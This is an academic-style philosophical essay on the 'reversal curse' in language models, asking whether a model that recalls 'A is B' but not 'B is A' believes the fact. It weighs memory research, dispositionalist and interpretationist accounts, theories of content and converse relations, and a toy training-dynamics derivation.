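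Students given the category names recalled more words from every list, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable for the list of 12 words in three categories. The difference was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students with the names recalled about 35 words, 19.8 (126%) more than students without them. When the students who had started with blank lines were given the category names for a second test, they too recalled more words from every list except the one with 12 words in three categories.

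Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guessing, as when a student sees "weapons" and writes "bomb" without remembering it, accounted for very little of the advantage from cues. They based this on published data on the words people think of when given a category. Even on a list where the cues had one of their smallest effects, the advantage was more than ten times what guessing would produce.

The two groups received the same treatment until the test began, so they must have stored the same amount on average. The students who could not produce the extra words had therefore stored them too. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that we cannot infer what is available in memory from what is accessible.

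The experiment does not show that people can recall an association in both directions, because the cues were category names, which the students had heard before the words. Even without cues, students who recalled both words from a category on one of the 48-word lists gave them in their original order 78% of the time.

### Who describes the reversal curse as a failure of recall

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* calls the failure a "backward recall deficiency". It argues that models could not choose the right name from a list if they had failed to understand that the name and the description belong to the same person. The LessWrong writer lumpenspace argues that the reversal curse is a normal effect of salience, and that psychologists call the human version associative recall asymmetry. The writer also proposes a network model of the causes, meant to apply to both brains and machines. The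 blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* similarly suggests that the failure lies in how models look up knowledge, not in how they reason.

None of these papers is meant to show that models have beliefs, and a model could fail in the same way people do for a different reason.

For facts learned with the description first, the models in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* could produce the name when asked but did no better than chance when choosing it from four options. People can also recall words they fail to recognise, although recognition is usually easier than recall, so this result need not mean that something other than memory is at work. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had sixteen people learn 48 pairs of words until they had twice gone through the list without error, and they then failed to recognise about 10% of the second words. His explanation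 was that the first word of a pair can be a better cue than the cues in a recognition test. Losing 10% is much less dramatic than falling to chance, so the parallel with human memory supports little more than the possibility of such a pattern.

### The lookup-table objection

A simple program could store a description next to each celebrity's name. It would return the description when someone types the name, but nothing when someone types the description. The forward and reverse rows of its access table would match the model's. If reaching the fact in one condition is enough for belief, the program believes that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. A defender of the view could also blame any failure on limited access, and then no evidence would count against the belief.

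Elga and Rayo offer a partial answer, which is that access tables represent behaviour only for agents that use their information, in the right sort of way, to further their goals. A phone book has no goals, so it can contain information without believing any of it. But we can't apply this answer to the model until we know whether it is an agent of that kind.

Requiring each row to cover many wordings doesn't exclude the program either. A program that matched only exact questions, such as "Who is Daphne Barrington?", would need a separate row for every wording, but a slightly better one could search each question for any name on its list and so handle as many wordings as the model does.

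The program cannot use the description for anything else. This suggests that information a subject can reach in some situation counts as believed only if the subject can, in that situation, combine it with other things it knows, draw the obvious conclusions and act on them. For example, Cassidy Hammond is described as the designer of a floating city. If we asked whether Hammond or Daphne Barrington would be the better person to consult about building on water, the program could only return their two descriptions. A model that believed both descriptions should choose Hammond and be able to say why.

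In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga build something similar into their theory of rational decision. They represent one state of mind by several sets of degrees of belief, each tied to a particular choice. They then assume "local coherence", which guarantees that obvious logical information becomes available as the agent's attention shifts. They make this assumption about rational agents and don't propose using it to separate beliefs from entries in a table.

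The constraint does not rule out one-way access. A model asked about Barrington by name can recall the description and write it down. Both halves of the fact are then in its prompt, where it can easily reverse them. The model can therefore be perfectly coherent when it starts from the name, even though it cannot recall the name when it starts from the description.

Rayo and Elga also think that rational agents must often reason in ways that make their state of mind more unified, as Lewis did when he corrected his map of Princeton. Chaudhry and colleagues' model does a little of this when it goes through the celebrities it can name until one fits the question. But its weights stay the same afterwards, so it has to search again in a new conversation, whereas Jack would probably remember his neighbour's name for a while once he had worked it out. This difference weakens the comparison with Jack,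 though it would be too strict to require a system to learn from every success in order to have beliefs.

### What further cues could bring out

This view also assumes that the model has something stored to reach. Tulving and Pearlstone could say that the words people had failed to recall were in storage because category names helped people recall them. A similar test for the model would keep the weights the same and add hints that don't include the name to the reverse question. If the right name became more probable than the hints alone could explain, the model would have had something in storage that the plain question failed to reach.

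The existing evidence of this sort is discouraging, since extra attributes did not help Allen-Zhu and Li's models and repeated attempts did not help the plain fine-tuned model of Chaudhry and colleagues. Human recall varies more. Koriat (2000) notes that someone who cannot think of an acquaintance's name may recall it later or recognise it among others. He cites an experiment in which people studied a list of words and recalled it three times in a row, and only about half of the words came up every time. This variation is a reason to think that a word is in memory even when someone fails to produce it. The model's reverse answers show no comparable sign that the name is stored, since the right name is no more probable than a random one.

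Showing the model the right name helps, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Tulving and Pearlstone chose not to rely on recognition tests because these supply the item the person would otherwise have to produce. Testing the model this way has a further problem, because the name is also the forward cue. A model that sees "Daphne Barrington" among the options can recall her description and compare it with the question, even if it has stored nothing that leads from the film to her.

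Research on other training methods raises the same doubt. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) compares methods that enable models to answer reverse questions, and reports that they work only when training makes the model predict the item that came first in the original statement. This suggests that these methods teach the reverse direction separately, and that ordinary forward training does not store it in a form that the right cue could retrieve.

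A defender of the view can reply that the model doesn't need a separate record of the fact in reverse. A phone book sorted by name contains the answer to whose number this is, even without a second list sorted by number, because a reader can find it by going through the entries. By the same reasoning, the model has the fact if it can find the answer by searching only what it has already learned. The search that Chaudhry and colleagues describe is the best evidence for this, since the model itself supplies both the names and the descriptions. It isn't as clean as Tulving and Pearlstone's evidence, because the researchers had to change the weights to teach the model to search, and the search often fails.

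Berglund and colleagues suggest that a model might infer the reversed statement without producing it, but they acknowledge in *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”* that nobody can test this directly. Their suggestion therefore helps a defender less than the reply from search, which researchers can test. But the reply from search compares the model to a phone book, and a phone book has no beliefs. Anyone who gives this reply still needs the constraint from the lookup-table objection, so they have to show that the model can reason and act on what it recalls about Barrington when it is given her name.

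## The view that there is no single yes-or-no answer

Some philosophers think "believes" refers to a broad pattern of behaviour, perhaps including conscious experience. The fine-tuned model shows part of this pattern. On their view, if researchers knew everything the model would say about Daphne Barrington in every possible conversation, they would have nothing left to find out about whether it really believes that she directed *A Journey Through Time*.

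Eric Schwitzgebel reaches this view by considering people who only partly fit the usual pattern of someone who holds a belief, and Daniel Dennett by considering how we attribute beliefs to people to predict what they will do. Neither developed his view with the reversal curse in mind.

### Part of the usual profile

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) defines each belief by its "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so, look there when she wants one, feel surprised if the fridge is empty and conclude that there is beer in the house. Anyone with all of these dispositions has the belief, and anyone with none of them lacks it, but no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. *In-Between Believing* (Schwitzgebel, 2001) argues that people often fall between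 these two cases.

One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Ellen, who studied Spanish at school. She readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when the anarchist is a man. He thinks it is fine to say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want to know what mistakes she would make in speech. In his view, there is no further fact about what she really believes. She isn't just moderately confident either, since she is quite sure of the rule when asked.

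The fine-tuned model does well in one direction and no better than chance in the other, so it isn't moderately confident either. An average of the two results would misdescribe its performance in both directions.

Schwitzgebel's memory is a closer comparison. He would recognise the last names of many people he knew at college, but he can't come up with them when asked. This mixture of dispositions doesn't puzzle us because it is familiar. The model's mixture is less familiar, because the model can answer an open question about the fact, but only if the question starts from the name.

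Some failures don't count against a belief. If Joe is stingy and tells a thirsty guest that he has no beer, we still say he believes there is beer in his fridge. Schwitzgebel gives no rule for which failures to excuse, but he thinks we consider how much of the pattern breaks down and how much that part matters. The model's failure is at most partly excused. It is limited to questions that leave out the name, but on those it is almost total, and finding the person who fits a description is a large part of what such a fact is useful for. Joe will also admit to the beer once his guest has gone, whereas the plain fine-tuned model kept failing over repeated attempts.

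How we should describe a partial case depends on our purpose. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has learned that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees or warriors. We might say she believes they landed there in 1620 if we are predicting her score in a quiz on dates, but not in other contexts. Similarly, saying that the model believes Barrington directed the film could help someone writing a profile of her, but it would mislead someone who wanted to look up directors by film title.

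This account is harder to apply to a language model, which may have no conscious experience. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel argues that something without conscious experience could be an in-between believer at best. A model without it would then be in between about everything, including facts it can answer in both directions. He therefore introduces "belief\*", which leaves experience out. His conditions for a model's having a belief\* include consistently producing the claim, or text consistent with it, when directly asked about it, and frequently producing it when it is relevant to something else. The fine-tuned model meets these conditions only in part. When asked "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?", it doesn't reliably produce the claim that Barrington did. This counts against the first condition if the question asks directly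 about that claim, and against the second if the claim is only relevant to the question.

### How much failure charity can absorb

Dennett thought that we attribute beliefs to predict behavior. We assume that a system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. If this predicts its behavior well enough, the system has those beliefs, and if two sets of attributions work equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a recent version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who were writing about ChatGPT. They say that a system has particular beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently" well, which leaves room for some failures.

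Under Donald Davidson's principle of charity, someone interpreting a stranger's language has to begin by assuming that the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. There is no other way to begin, because the sentences the stranger accepts depend on both what her words mean and what she believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Suppose a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a "yawl", which is a similar sailing boat with its smaller mast further back. Davidson thought it more likely that the friend uses the word differently than that he has misjudged where the mast is. The principle allows for mistakes, but it requires enough agreement elsewhere to make clear what a mistake is about, which is a form of holism.

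A charitable interpreter might therefore first consider whether "is" has an unusual meaning for the fine-tuned model. If the word expressed a relation that holds in only one direction, the model could accept "Daphne Barrington is the director" and be unable to say who the director is without making a mistake. But the model reverses statements with the same word when they are in its prompt, so the interpreter has to accept that it understands "is" and treat the failure as an exception.

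Dennett, in a reply to Stephen Stich, discussed a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives 11 cents in change instead of 13. We still treat the boy as someone who knows his price, and we expect him to apologise and hand over two more cents when we point out the mistake. But Dennett doubted that there must be a precise answer to what the boy believed when he gave the wrong change. The assumption of rationality has failed at that point, and an explanation would have to come from how his mind works.

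The boy's slip does little to weaken the interpreter's predictions because it is rare and easily corrected. The model's failure is more frequent and lasts longer, but it is also more predictable. An interpreter who knows the training data can predict that the model will fail when the question leaves out whatever came first in the training sentences. Making an exception for those questions removes only the predictions about them. If the interpreter instead declared an exception after each wrong answer, the attribution would have no content, because "the model believes this, except when it answers as if it didn't" is compatible with anything the model could do.

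An exception can have clear limits and still be too large. If we say that the model believes the fact but exclude every prediction except that it will answer forward questions, we have said only that it answers forward questions.

### Two descriptions of one model

We could say that the model believes A is B but can recall it only when given A, or just that it answers B when given A. Both descriptions fit the model's success on forward questions and its failure on reverse ones, so we can't use those results to decide which is better.

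They differ in what they predict when the model is given Barrington's name. If the model believes that she directed the film, it should object when a user calls her a dentist who has never worked in film. It should also be able to combine the fact with new information. Suppose the prompt says that the director of *A Journey Through Time* lives in Lisbon and asks where Daphne Barrington lives. A model that believes the fact and can recall it from her name should answer Lisbon.

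The plainer description gives us reason to expect only that the film will come up when her name does, perhaps even where it is irrelevant. If the model also passes these tests, someone who prefers the plainer description can add each success to it. But the description then becomes a list of things that people who believe the fact would do, and "believes" is a shorter way to say that.

An interpretationist will say that the choice between the two descriptions is only a choice of words if both predict exactly the same behaviour, but nobody has yet shown that they do. Experiments that give the model both halves of the fact provide some of the evidence for comparing the two descriptions.

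Not everyone accepts that predicting a model's behaviour is enough to establish what it believes. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who attribute a degree of confidence to a model generally mean it literally, as a factual claim. They think that models may have such states, but that the claims could still be generally false because the methods of measurement may not track those states. An interpretationist has less reason for this worry. A measure could predict behaviour badly, but if it predicted all of the model's behaviour well, there would be nothing further for it to get wrong.

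### Whether the failure is irrational

Dennett's method assumes that the system is rational, so it matters whether standards of rationality apply to language models. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes irrational from arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, because the standards don't apply to it.

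Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. If you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, your imagining isn't defective just because it is false, but a belief with the same content would be. The states of a pre-trained model are instead judged by how well they help the model predict text. They can meet that standard without being true, and much of the text contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models are generally arational. But if developers then reward a model for truthful answers, its states may acquire truth as a standard and become beliefs. Norms of coherence, such as the norm against believing both a claim and its negation, would apply to these beliefs.

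Hofweber and colleagues do not discuss the reversal curse, but their distinction separates the models in the reversal experiments. The GPT-3 and Llama-1 models had no such training in truthfulness, so their failure cannot be a lapse in rationality. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a chat model of the kind to which the norms could apply. It makes no difference that researchers put the facts about Barrington into its weights afterwards, since Hofweber and colleagues think that a model which aims at truth should be coherent however it came to be in its present state. (Training it on invented biographies might have weakened that aim.)

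Whether the norms condemn the reversal failure depends on what coherence requires. Hofweber and colleagues measure a model's credence in a claim, meaning how strongly the model believes it, by asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probabilities of agreement and disagreement:

credence in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If the model agrees with probability 0.6, disagrees with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.75. They argue that if a model aims at truth, its credences should obey the laws of probability. Its credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and it should have equal credence in claims that must be true or false together.

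A model would break this rule if it agreed that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time* but denied that the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. The open-ended reverse questions don't test for this, or for violations of Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition, because the model only has to supply a missing name. By this rule, failing those questions is a limit of memory, and it would be a lapse in rationality only if the model also judged the two complete sentences differently.

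In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested coherence in a similar way. They asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings, then counted how often the models that accepted the premises also accepted the conclusion. A model with the reversal curse could pass this test, because the questions contain everything it has to judge.

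Hofweber and colleagues also warn that a model may be incoherent because it is matching contradictory text. A model trained on such text and then rewarded for truthfulness is under pressure both to match the text and to be consistent. To separate these pressures, researchers need training data whose coherence they control. The invented celebrities come close to this, since the documents about Barrington agree with one another. If a model judged the two complete sentences differently, contradictions in the documents about her could not be the reason.

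### Testing whether beliefs predict choices

Smolin and Wilder based an experiment on the interpretationist idea. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on decisions that depended on an unknown yes-or-no fact. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment would produce the higher average result.

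Each of the three subjects had 500 cases, and the researchers used 16 prompts for each case. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rougher judgement of how likely the fact was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For instance, one prompt offered a bet that wins nine points if the patient is ill and loses one if not, which is worth taking when the chance of illness is above 10%. Another directly told the model to recommend screening above that threshold.

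Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single hidden number could account for all of these responses. The number, z, lies between 0 and 1 and stands for how strongly the model believes the unknown fact. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. They estimated α and β for each kind of prompt, and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief could only make the corresponding action more likely. This restriction matters because, without it, a single number could encode almost any behaviour. On new cases, they worked out z from the probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse.

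For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. In the best models, the answer to the one question about numerical probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models were also more affected by wording, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

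This is good evidence that attributing beliefs can help to predict what a model will do. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all of it and still deny that the models believe anything. The experiment's main limit for the reversal curse is that it doesn't test the direction of recall. The facts of every case, whether the patient's age and blood-pressure history or the transcript of the game, were in the prompt, so the model never had to recall them from its weights.

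Researchers could extend the method by fine-tuning a model on facts in one order and then giving it decisions that mention only the name or only the description. If the reversal curse affects choices as it affects answers, a number estimated from decisions about "Daphne Barrington" should predict other decisions that use her name but not decisions about "the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Smolin and Wilder tried using two hidden numbers instead of one and found no improvement in their subjects. If a second number helped here, the best summary of the model's state would include a separate strength of belief for each direction, and there would be no single answer to how strongly the model believes the fact.

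### Whether a description is enough

The obvious objection to this view is that it describes the reversal curse without explaining it. Calling the model an in-between believer only repeats that it answers one question and not the other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Against dispositionalism* (2018), instead defend a form of representationalism and describe general patterns in how people acquire, store and change beliefs. Moore and Botterill, in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023), also criticise Schwitzgebel's account. Unlike his account, "deep" accounts identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern of behaviour. With a deep account of the model, we could at least try to explain what fine-tuning stored and why it leads from the name to the film but not back.

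Schwitzgebel does not object to studying what goes on inside a mind, but he replies that such research tells us how a particular kind of system works, not what belief is. Even if we learned which brain states make people extraverted, extraversion would still be a matter of how they tend to act and feel. If two friends had all the same dispositions but very different brains, we would want one word for what they had in common, and he thinks that word is "belief". In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he accuses representationalists of mistaking a "cartoon sketch of the mind" for its real structure. He also considers the question of how many beliefs someone has stored a pseudo-puzzle. If he is right, we need not decide whether the model has one belief about Barrington or two.

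Part of his case rests on how little we know about the mind. In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), a blog post, he says he would abandon dispositionalism if researchers found the structure that someone has when they believe their daughter is at school. Such a structure may be easier to find in a language model than in a person, because researchers with access to a model's weights can inspect and change them. But a structure found in one family of models might be absent from people and from other models, and we would still want a word for what they all had in common.

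The reply works as a defence of how to use the word "belief", but it doesn't explain why the model recalls a fact in only one direction. Interpretationists need part of that explanation even to make predictions. To predict which question the model will fail about a new fact without testing it, they need to know the order in which it learned the fact's two halves.

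## Whether "A is B" and "B is A" state one fact or two

A model can believe the forward statement without believing the reversed one only if the two express different facts. Whether they do depends on the kind of statement, and researchers have used "A is B" for several kinds. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, found the idea "somewhat ambiguously defined" and restated it in terms of relations. The reversal of aRb (a stands in relation R to b) is bR⁻¹a, where R⁻¹ is the converse relation. For example, "is a child of" is the converse of "is a parent of", and "is worse than" is the converse of "is better than".

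### Kinds of reversible statement

| Kind of statement | Example | Right answers to the reverse question | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names for one person | Cicero is Tully | One | None |
| A name and a description that fits only one person | Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time* | One | Experiment 1 of Berglund and colleagues; Chaudhry and colleagues; Allen-Zhu and Li, when the question gives all the attributes |
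| A relation that pairs things one to one | Ann is Bob's wife | One | Ma and colleagues |
| A relation that can link one thing to many | Malia Obama's father is Barack Obama | Often several | Experiment 2 of Berglund and colleagues; many of the Wikipedia facts of Calderon and colleagues |

The usual argument that the failure is a logical one starts from identity. Berglund and colleagues point out that if A = B, then B = A, because identity is symmetric. None of the main experiments used two names for one person, but the invented celebrities fit the argument well enough, since Berglund and colleagues meant each description to pick out one person. The word "the" matters a lot here. "Daphne Barrington is a director" can't be reversed in this way, because many other people are directors too.

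*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that the symmetry of identity does not apply to natural language, where people can rarely reverse a sentence without changing its meaning. For example, someone who likens mental illness to physical illness is making a different point from someone who likens physical illness to mental illness. This is a good reason not to want a model that reverses every sentence containing "is". Even Berglund and colleagues, in a list of relations for future study, pair "X implies Y" with "Not X implies not Y", which does not follow from it. But the objection doesn't justify the failure on Barrington. Putting the film first may change the emphasis, but both versions are true in exactly the same possible situations.

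When a relation can link one thing to many, an answer the researchers weren't looking for may still be right. A model that knows who Malia Obama's father is can correctly answer "Sasha" when asked to name a child of Barack Obama. Experiment 2 allowed ten tries at each reverse question, but a model that believes a celebrity is her mother's child might still get no credit because it names her brother every time.

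Experiment 3 doesn't fit any row of the table, because it used instructions. The two training sets gave the same instructions in a different word order, and the test was the same for both. The model failed when the answer came first in training, and that can't be because it learned one thing and was tested on another.

### Changing the relation and keeping the order of the names

Going from "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" to "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" changes both the order of the names and the word for the relation. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, made these two changes separately. They took 1,513 pairs of celebrity and parent from Berglund and colleagues' data and trained four copies of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, each on a different form of sentence.

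One copy learned from sentences of the form "A's father is B" (or "mother"), where A is the celebrity. It answered "Whose child is A?" correctly 92% of the time, even though the question used "child" instead of "father", but it scored 6% on "Who is B's child?" Using the word from training hardly helped, since it scored about 10% on "Whose father is B?"

Guo and colleagues conclude that the model understands how "father" and "child" are related but fails because of the order of the names. The people were real, so some of the 92% may come from pretraining data about them. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute the reversal curse to ignorance of converse relations.

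Another copy, trained on "A is B's child", scored 99% on "Whose child is A?" but only 79% when asked who A's "father" or "mother" was. The training sentence did not specify which parent B was. Strictly, the converse of "child of" is "parent of", not "father of", so these two training sentences do not carry the same information.

### One state of affairs under two descriptions

Metaphysicians have asked whether converse relations give rise to one state of affairs or two, though not with language models in mind. Plate (2022) takes it as a "non-negotiable datum" that Abelard's loving Héloïse is the same state of affairs as Héloïse's being loved by Abelard. But loving and being loved by seem to be different relations, because love is sometimes unrequited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) describes three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

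- A relation that can hold in one direction only is distinct from its converse.
- A state that arises from a relation is identical to the state that arises from its converse.
- No state arises from more than one relation.

If loving and being loved by are different relations, and no state arises from more than one relation, then Abelard's loving Héloïse and Héloïse's being loved by Abelard are two states. This contradicts the second claim, that they are the same state.

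Kit Fine used this conflict in "Neutral Relations" (2000) to argue against the view that a relation has a direction, running from one thing to another. One alternative, called positionalism, gives each relation slots that have no order. Parenthood would have one slot for the parent and one for the child. If Ann fills the parent slot and Bob the child slot, there is one state of affairs, which we can describe as "Ann is Bob's parent" or "Bob is Ann's child". Fine preferred a view without slots, on which we tell "a loves b" from "b loves a" by comparing each with other states that involve the same relation.

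Williamson (1985), in *Converse relations*, argued from language that a relation and its converse are the same relation. We normally take "loves" to stand for loving, and take this relation to run from the first person named to the second. But suppose "loves" stood for being loved by, and the relation ran from the second person named to the first. Every sentence containing "loves" would be true in exactly the same cases as before. So if loving and being loved by were different relations, nothing about our use of the word could settle which one it stands for.

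The dispute is still open. Orilia (2022) counts Peter van Inwagen among those who accept distinct converses, and Scott Dixon defends that view against Fine's argument. One possible defence is to reject the claim that the states are identical, which rests mainly on intuition. But if we read Daphne Barrington's case as an identity, it doesn't depend on the outcome, because even on the view Dixon defends, a symmetric relation such as identity is its own converse.

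Even if Fine and Williamson are right, it would not follow that there is only one belief. "Cicero was bald" and "Tully was bald" describe the same state of affairs, since Tully is an old English name for Cicero, but someone who has not learned this can believe the first and doubt the second. To count beliefs, we need an account of their content.

### Daphne Barrington on two accounts of content

David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker defended a coarse account of content, on which the content of a belief is the set of possible situations in which it is true. The situations in which Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time* are the same as those in which the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. On this account, then, there is one belief, which the model either has or lacks. If its forward answers show that it has the belief, its failure on reverse questions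 must be a failure of access. That can happen even in models that fill in missing words in any order. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that such a model may be able in principle to predict in the reverse direction and yet fail to retrieve a newly edited fact when asked the reverse question.

The coarse account has trouble with two names for one person. Cicero could not have been anyone other than himself, so "Cicero is Tully" is true in every possible situation in which he exists, just as "Cicero is Cicero" is. That makes it hard to explain how anyone could learn that Cicero is Tully. Stalnaker answered that what we learn in such cases is partly about the words, namely that both names refer to the same man. Barrington's case doesn't raise this problem, because someone else could have directed the film.

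On a fine-grained account, contents have parts and a structure, like sentences, as in Fodor's theory of inner sentences. The model might have stored an inner sentence that starts with Barrington but none that starts with the film. It would then have one of two beliefs, and would fail because it had not inferred the second from the first.

But a fine-grained account doesn't have to count two beliefs here. A thinker might translate both English sentences into an inner language that has only one way to record the fact, with a fixed slot for the director and another for the film. Experiments can test whether a model has anything like this. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) represents the relation "husband" as a matrix (a grid of numbers). In models without the reversal curse, flipping the matrix across its diagonal gave the relation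 "wife", but models with the curse had no such structure. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* found signs that models that can answer in both directions may still store the fact as two separate entries.

Gottlob Frege's views lie between these accounts. In 1879 he held that "the Greeks defeated the Persians" and "the Persians were defeated by the Greeks" have the same conceptual content. He later proposed that two sentences express different thoughts if someone who understands both could accept one and reject the other. By this test, "Cicero was bald" and "Tully was bald" express different thoughts, but the two sentences about Barrington seem to express the same thought, since anyone who understood both and accepted only one would be confused. Failing to supply a missing name does not amount to rejecting the sentence.

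### The argument from symmetry

Someone who thinks there are two beliefs might still argue that the model must have both. Identity is symmetric, the argument goes, so whoever believes that A is B believes that B is A. This doesn't follow. The symmetry of identity means that if A is B, then B is A, which is a claim about A and B and not about what anyone believes. The argument needs the further premise that people believe the obvious consequences of their beliefs. (On the coarse account it needs no such premise, because there is no second belief to infer.)

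The premise is implausible if every belief has to be stored separately. Gilbert Harman gives the example of 104 + 3 = 107, which people believe without needing an explicit mental representation of it. Philosophers including Hartry Field and William Lycan distinguished explicit, or core, beliefs from tacit ones, which a person can swiftly derive from what is stored. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), Schwitzgebel gives the example of Cynthia, who has stored the belief that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her refrigerator door. She also believes that there are fewer than five, fewer than six and so on without end, and it is implausible that she has stored each of these beliefs separately.

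The reversed statement about Barrington looks like a good candidate for a tacit belief. It follows from the forward statement in one short step, and models take that step easily when the forward statement is in the prompt. If "swiftly derivable" refers only to the number of steps, the model tacitly believes that the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington.

But the model has to recall the premise before it can derive anything from it. Guo and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompt. For the question "Who is B's child?", the examples recalled a sentence in the form used in training and then reversed it, as in "C's father is D. D is C's child." The copy trained on "A's father is B" still scored only 6%. To follow the examples, it would have had to begin with A's name, which was the answer. On "Whose child is A?", which includes that name, worked examples raised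 its score from 92% to almost 100%.

The search by which Chaudhry and colleagues' model found some reverse answers is a derivation, but hardly a swift one.

We credit Cynthia with the tacit belief that there are fewer than 100 bottles because she would readily agree, would be surprised to learn otherwise and relies on it when she acts. A question about the number of bottles brings her stored belief to mind. The fine-tuned model can derive the reversed statement when the question includes Barrington's name, but not when it mentions only the film. So in the cases that the reversal curse concerns, the model lacks the readiness to use what it has learned that made Cynthia's tacit belief plausible.

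Being able to derive a fact quickly may not amount to already believing it. Schwitzgebel points out that anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can quickly work out that 112 is not. Until they add the digits, though, it seems wrong to say they already believe this, because they are only disposed to believe it. Similarly, a model that recalls Barrington's description from her name and then reverses it may only then be forming the belief that the person described is Barrington.

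Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone could test which beliefs are core and which are tacit. Whether Cynthia had stored that there is beer in the fridge or that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, her answers would be much the same. The test is a little easier with language models, because researchers can choose which sentence to train on and then compare the answers in both directions. But the result doesn't support tacit belief, because the model has trouble deriving the reversed sentence, which is the one that ought to be tacit.

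The two accounts of content are closer than they first appear, because both need an explanation of why the film's title doesn't lead the model to what it learned about Barrington. On the fine account, the model lacks the second belief because it hasn't inferred it from the first, and it doesn't infer it when asked the reverse question because it can't retrieve the first. On the coarse account, the model has one belief and can't retrieve it.

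## What training stores and why it runs in one direction

Next-token training on "A is B" makes a model better at predicting B from A, and a very small model shows why this need not help predict A from B.

Suppose a model has only four words, a, b, c and d, and predicts each word from the one before it. Its weights are a table of scores, W[x, y], with a row for the current word x and a column for each possible next word y. The model turns the scores in a row into probabilities with a standard formula called softmax:

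p(y | x) = exp(W[x, y]) / (the sum of exp(W[x, z]) over all four words z)

All scores start at zero, so every word has a probability of 0.25. We then train the model once on "a b". Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each score in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the log-probability of the actual next word. With a step size of 1, it adds 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 to the score for b after a and subtracts 0.25 from each of the other scores in that row.

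| Current word | Score for a | Score for b | Score for c | Score for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of b after a rises from 0.25 to about 0.48, but the probability of a after b stays at 0.25 because it depends only on row b, which has not changed. Training on "a b" thousands of times would bring the first probability close to 1 and still leave the second at 0.25.

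We could fix this by training the model to predict a from b, which would raise W[b, a] directly, or by tying the two scores together, so that raising W[a, b] also raised W[b, a]. Most remedies for the reversal curse take the first approach. A few try the second, and these matter more for the question of belief.

### From the table to a transformer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives each token (a word or part of a word) a list of numbers called an embedding and processes all the embeddings with the same weights. It has no separate weight for each pair of words, so training on one sentence can change predictions about others. The result for the table therefore might not hold for transformers.

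Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that it does carry over in two simplified cases. In one, the model scores y after x by multiplying x's embedding, a matrix of weights and y's embedding together. If each embedding were a single 1 among zeros, the matrix would be exactly the table above. The proof instead uses long random embeddings, which barely overlap, so training on one order still has almost no effect on the other. The training set also contained other pairs in both orders, which could have taught the model that such pairs are reversible, but this did not help.

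The other case is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences such as "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its converse. Zhu and colleagues proved that the probability of the right answer approaches 1 for sentences in the training set. For a reversed sentence that is not in the training set, that probability never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size, so the model does no better than a random guess.

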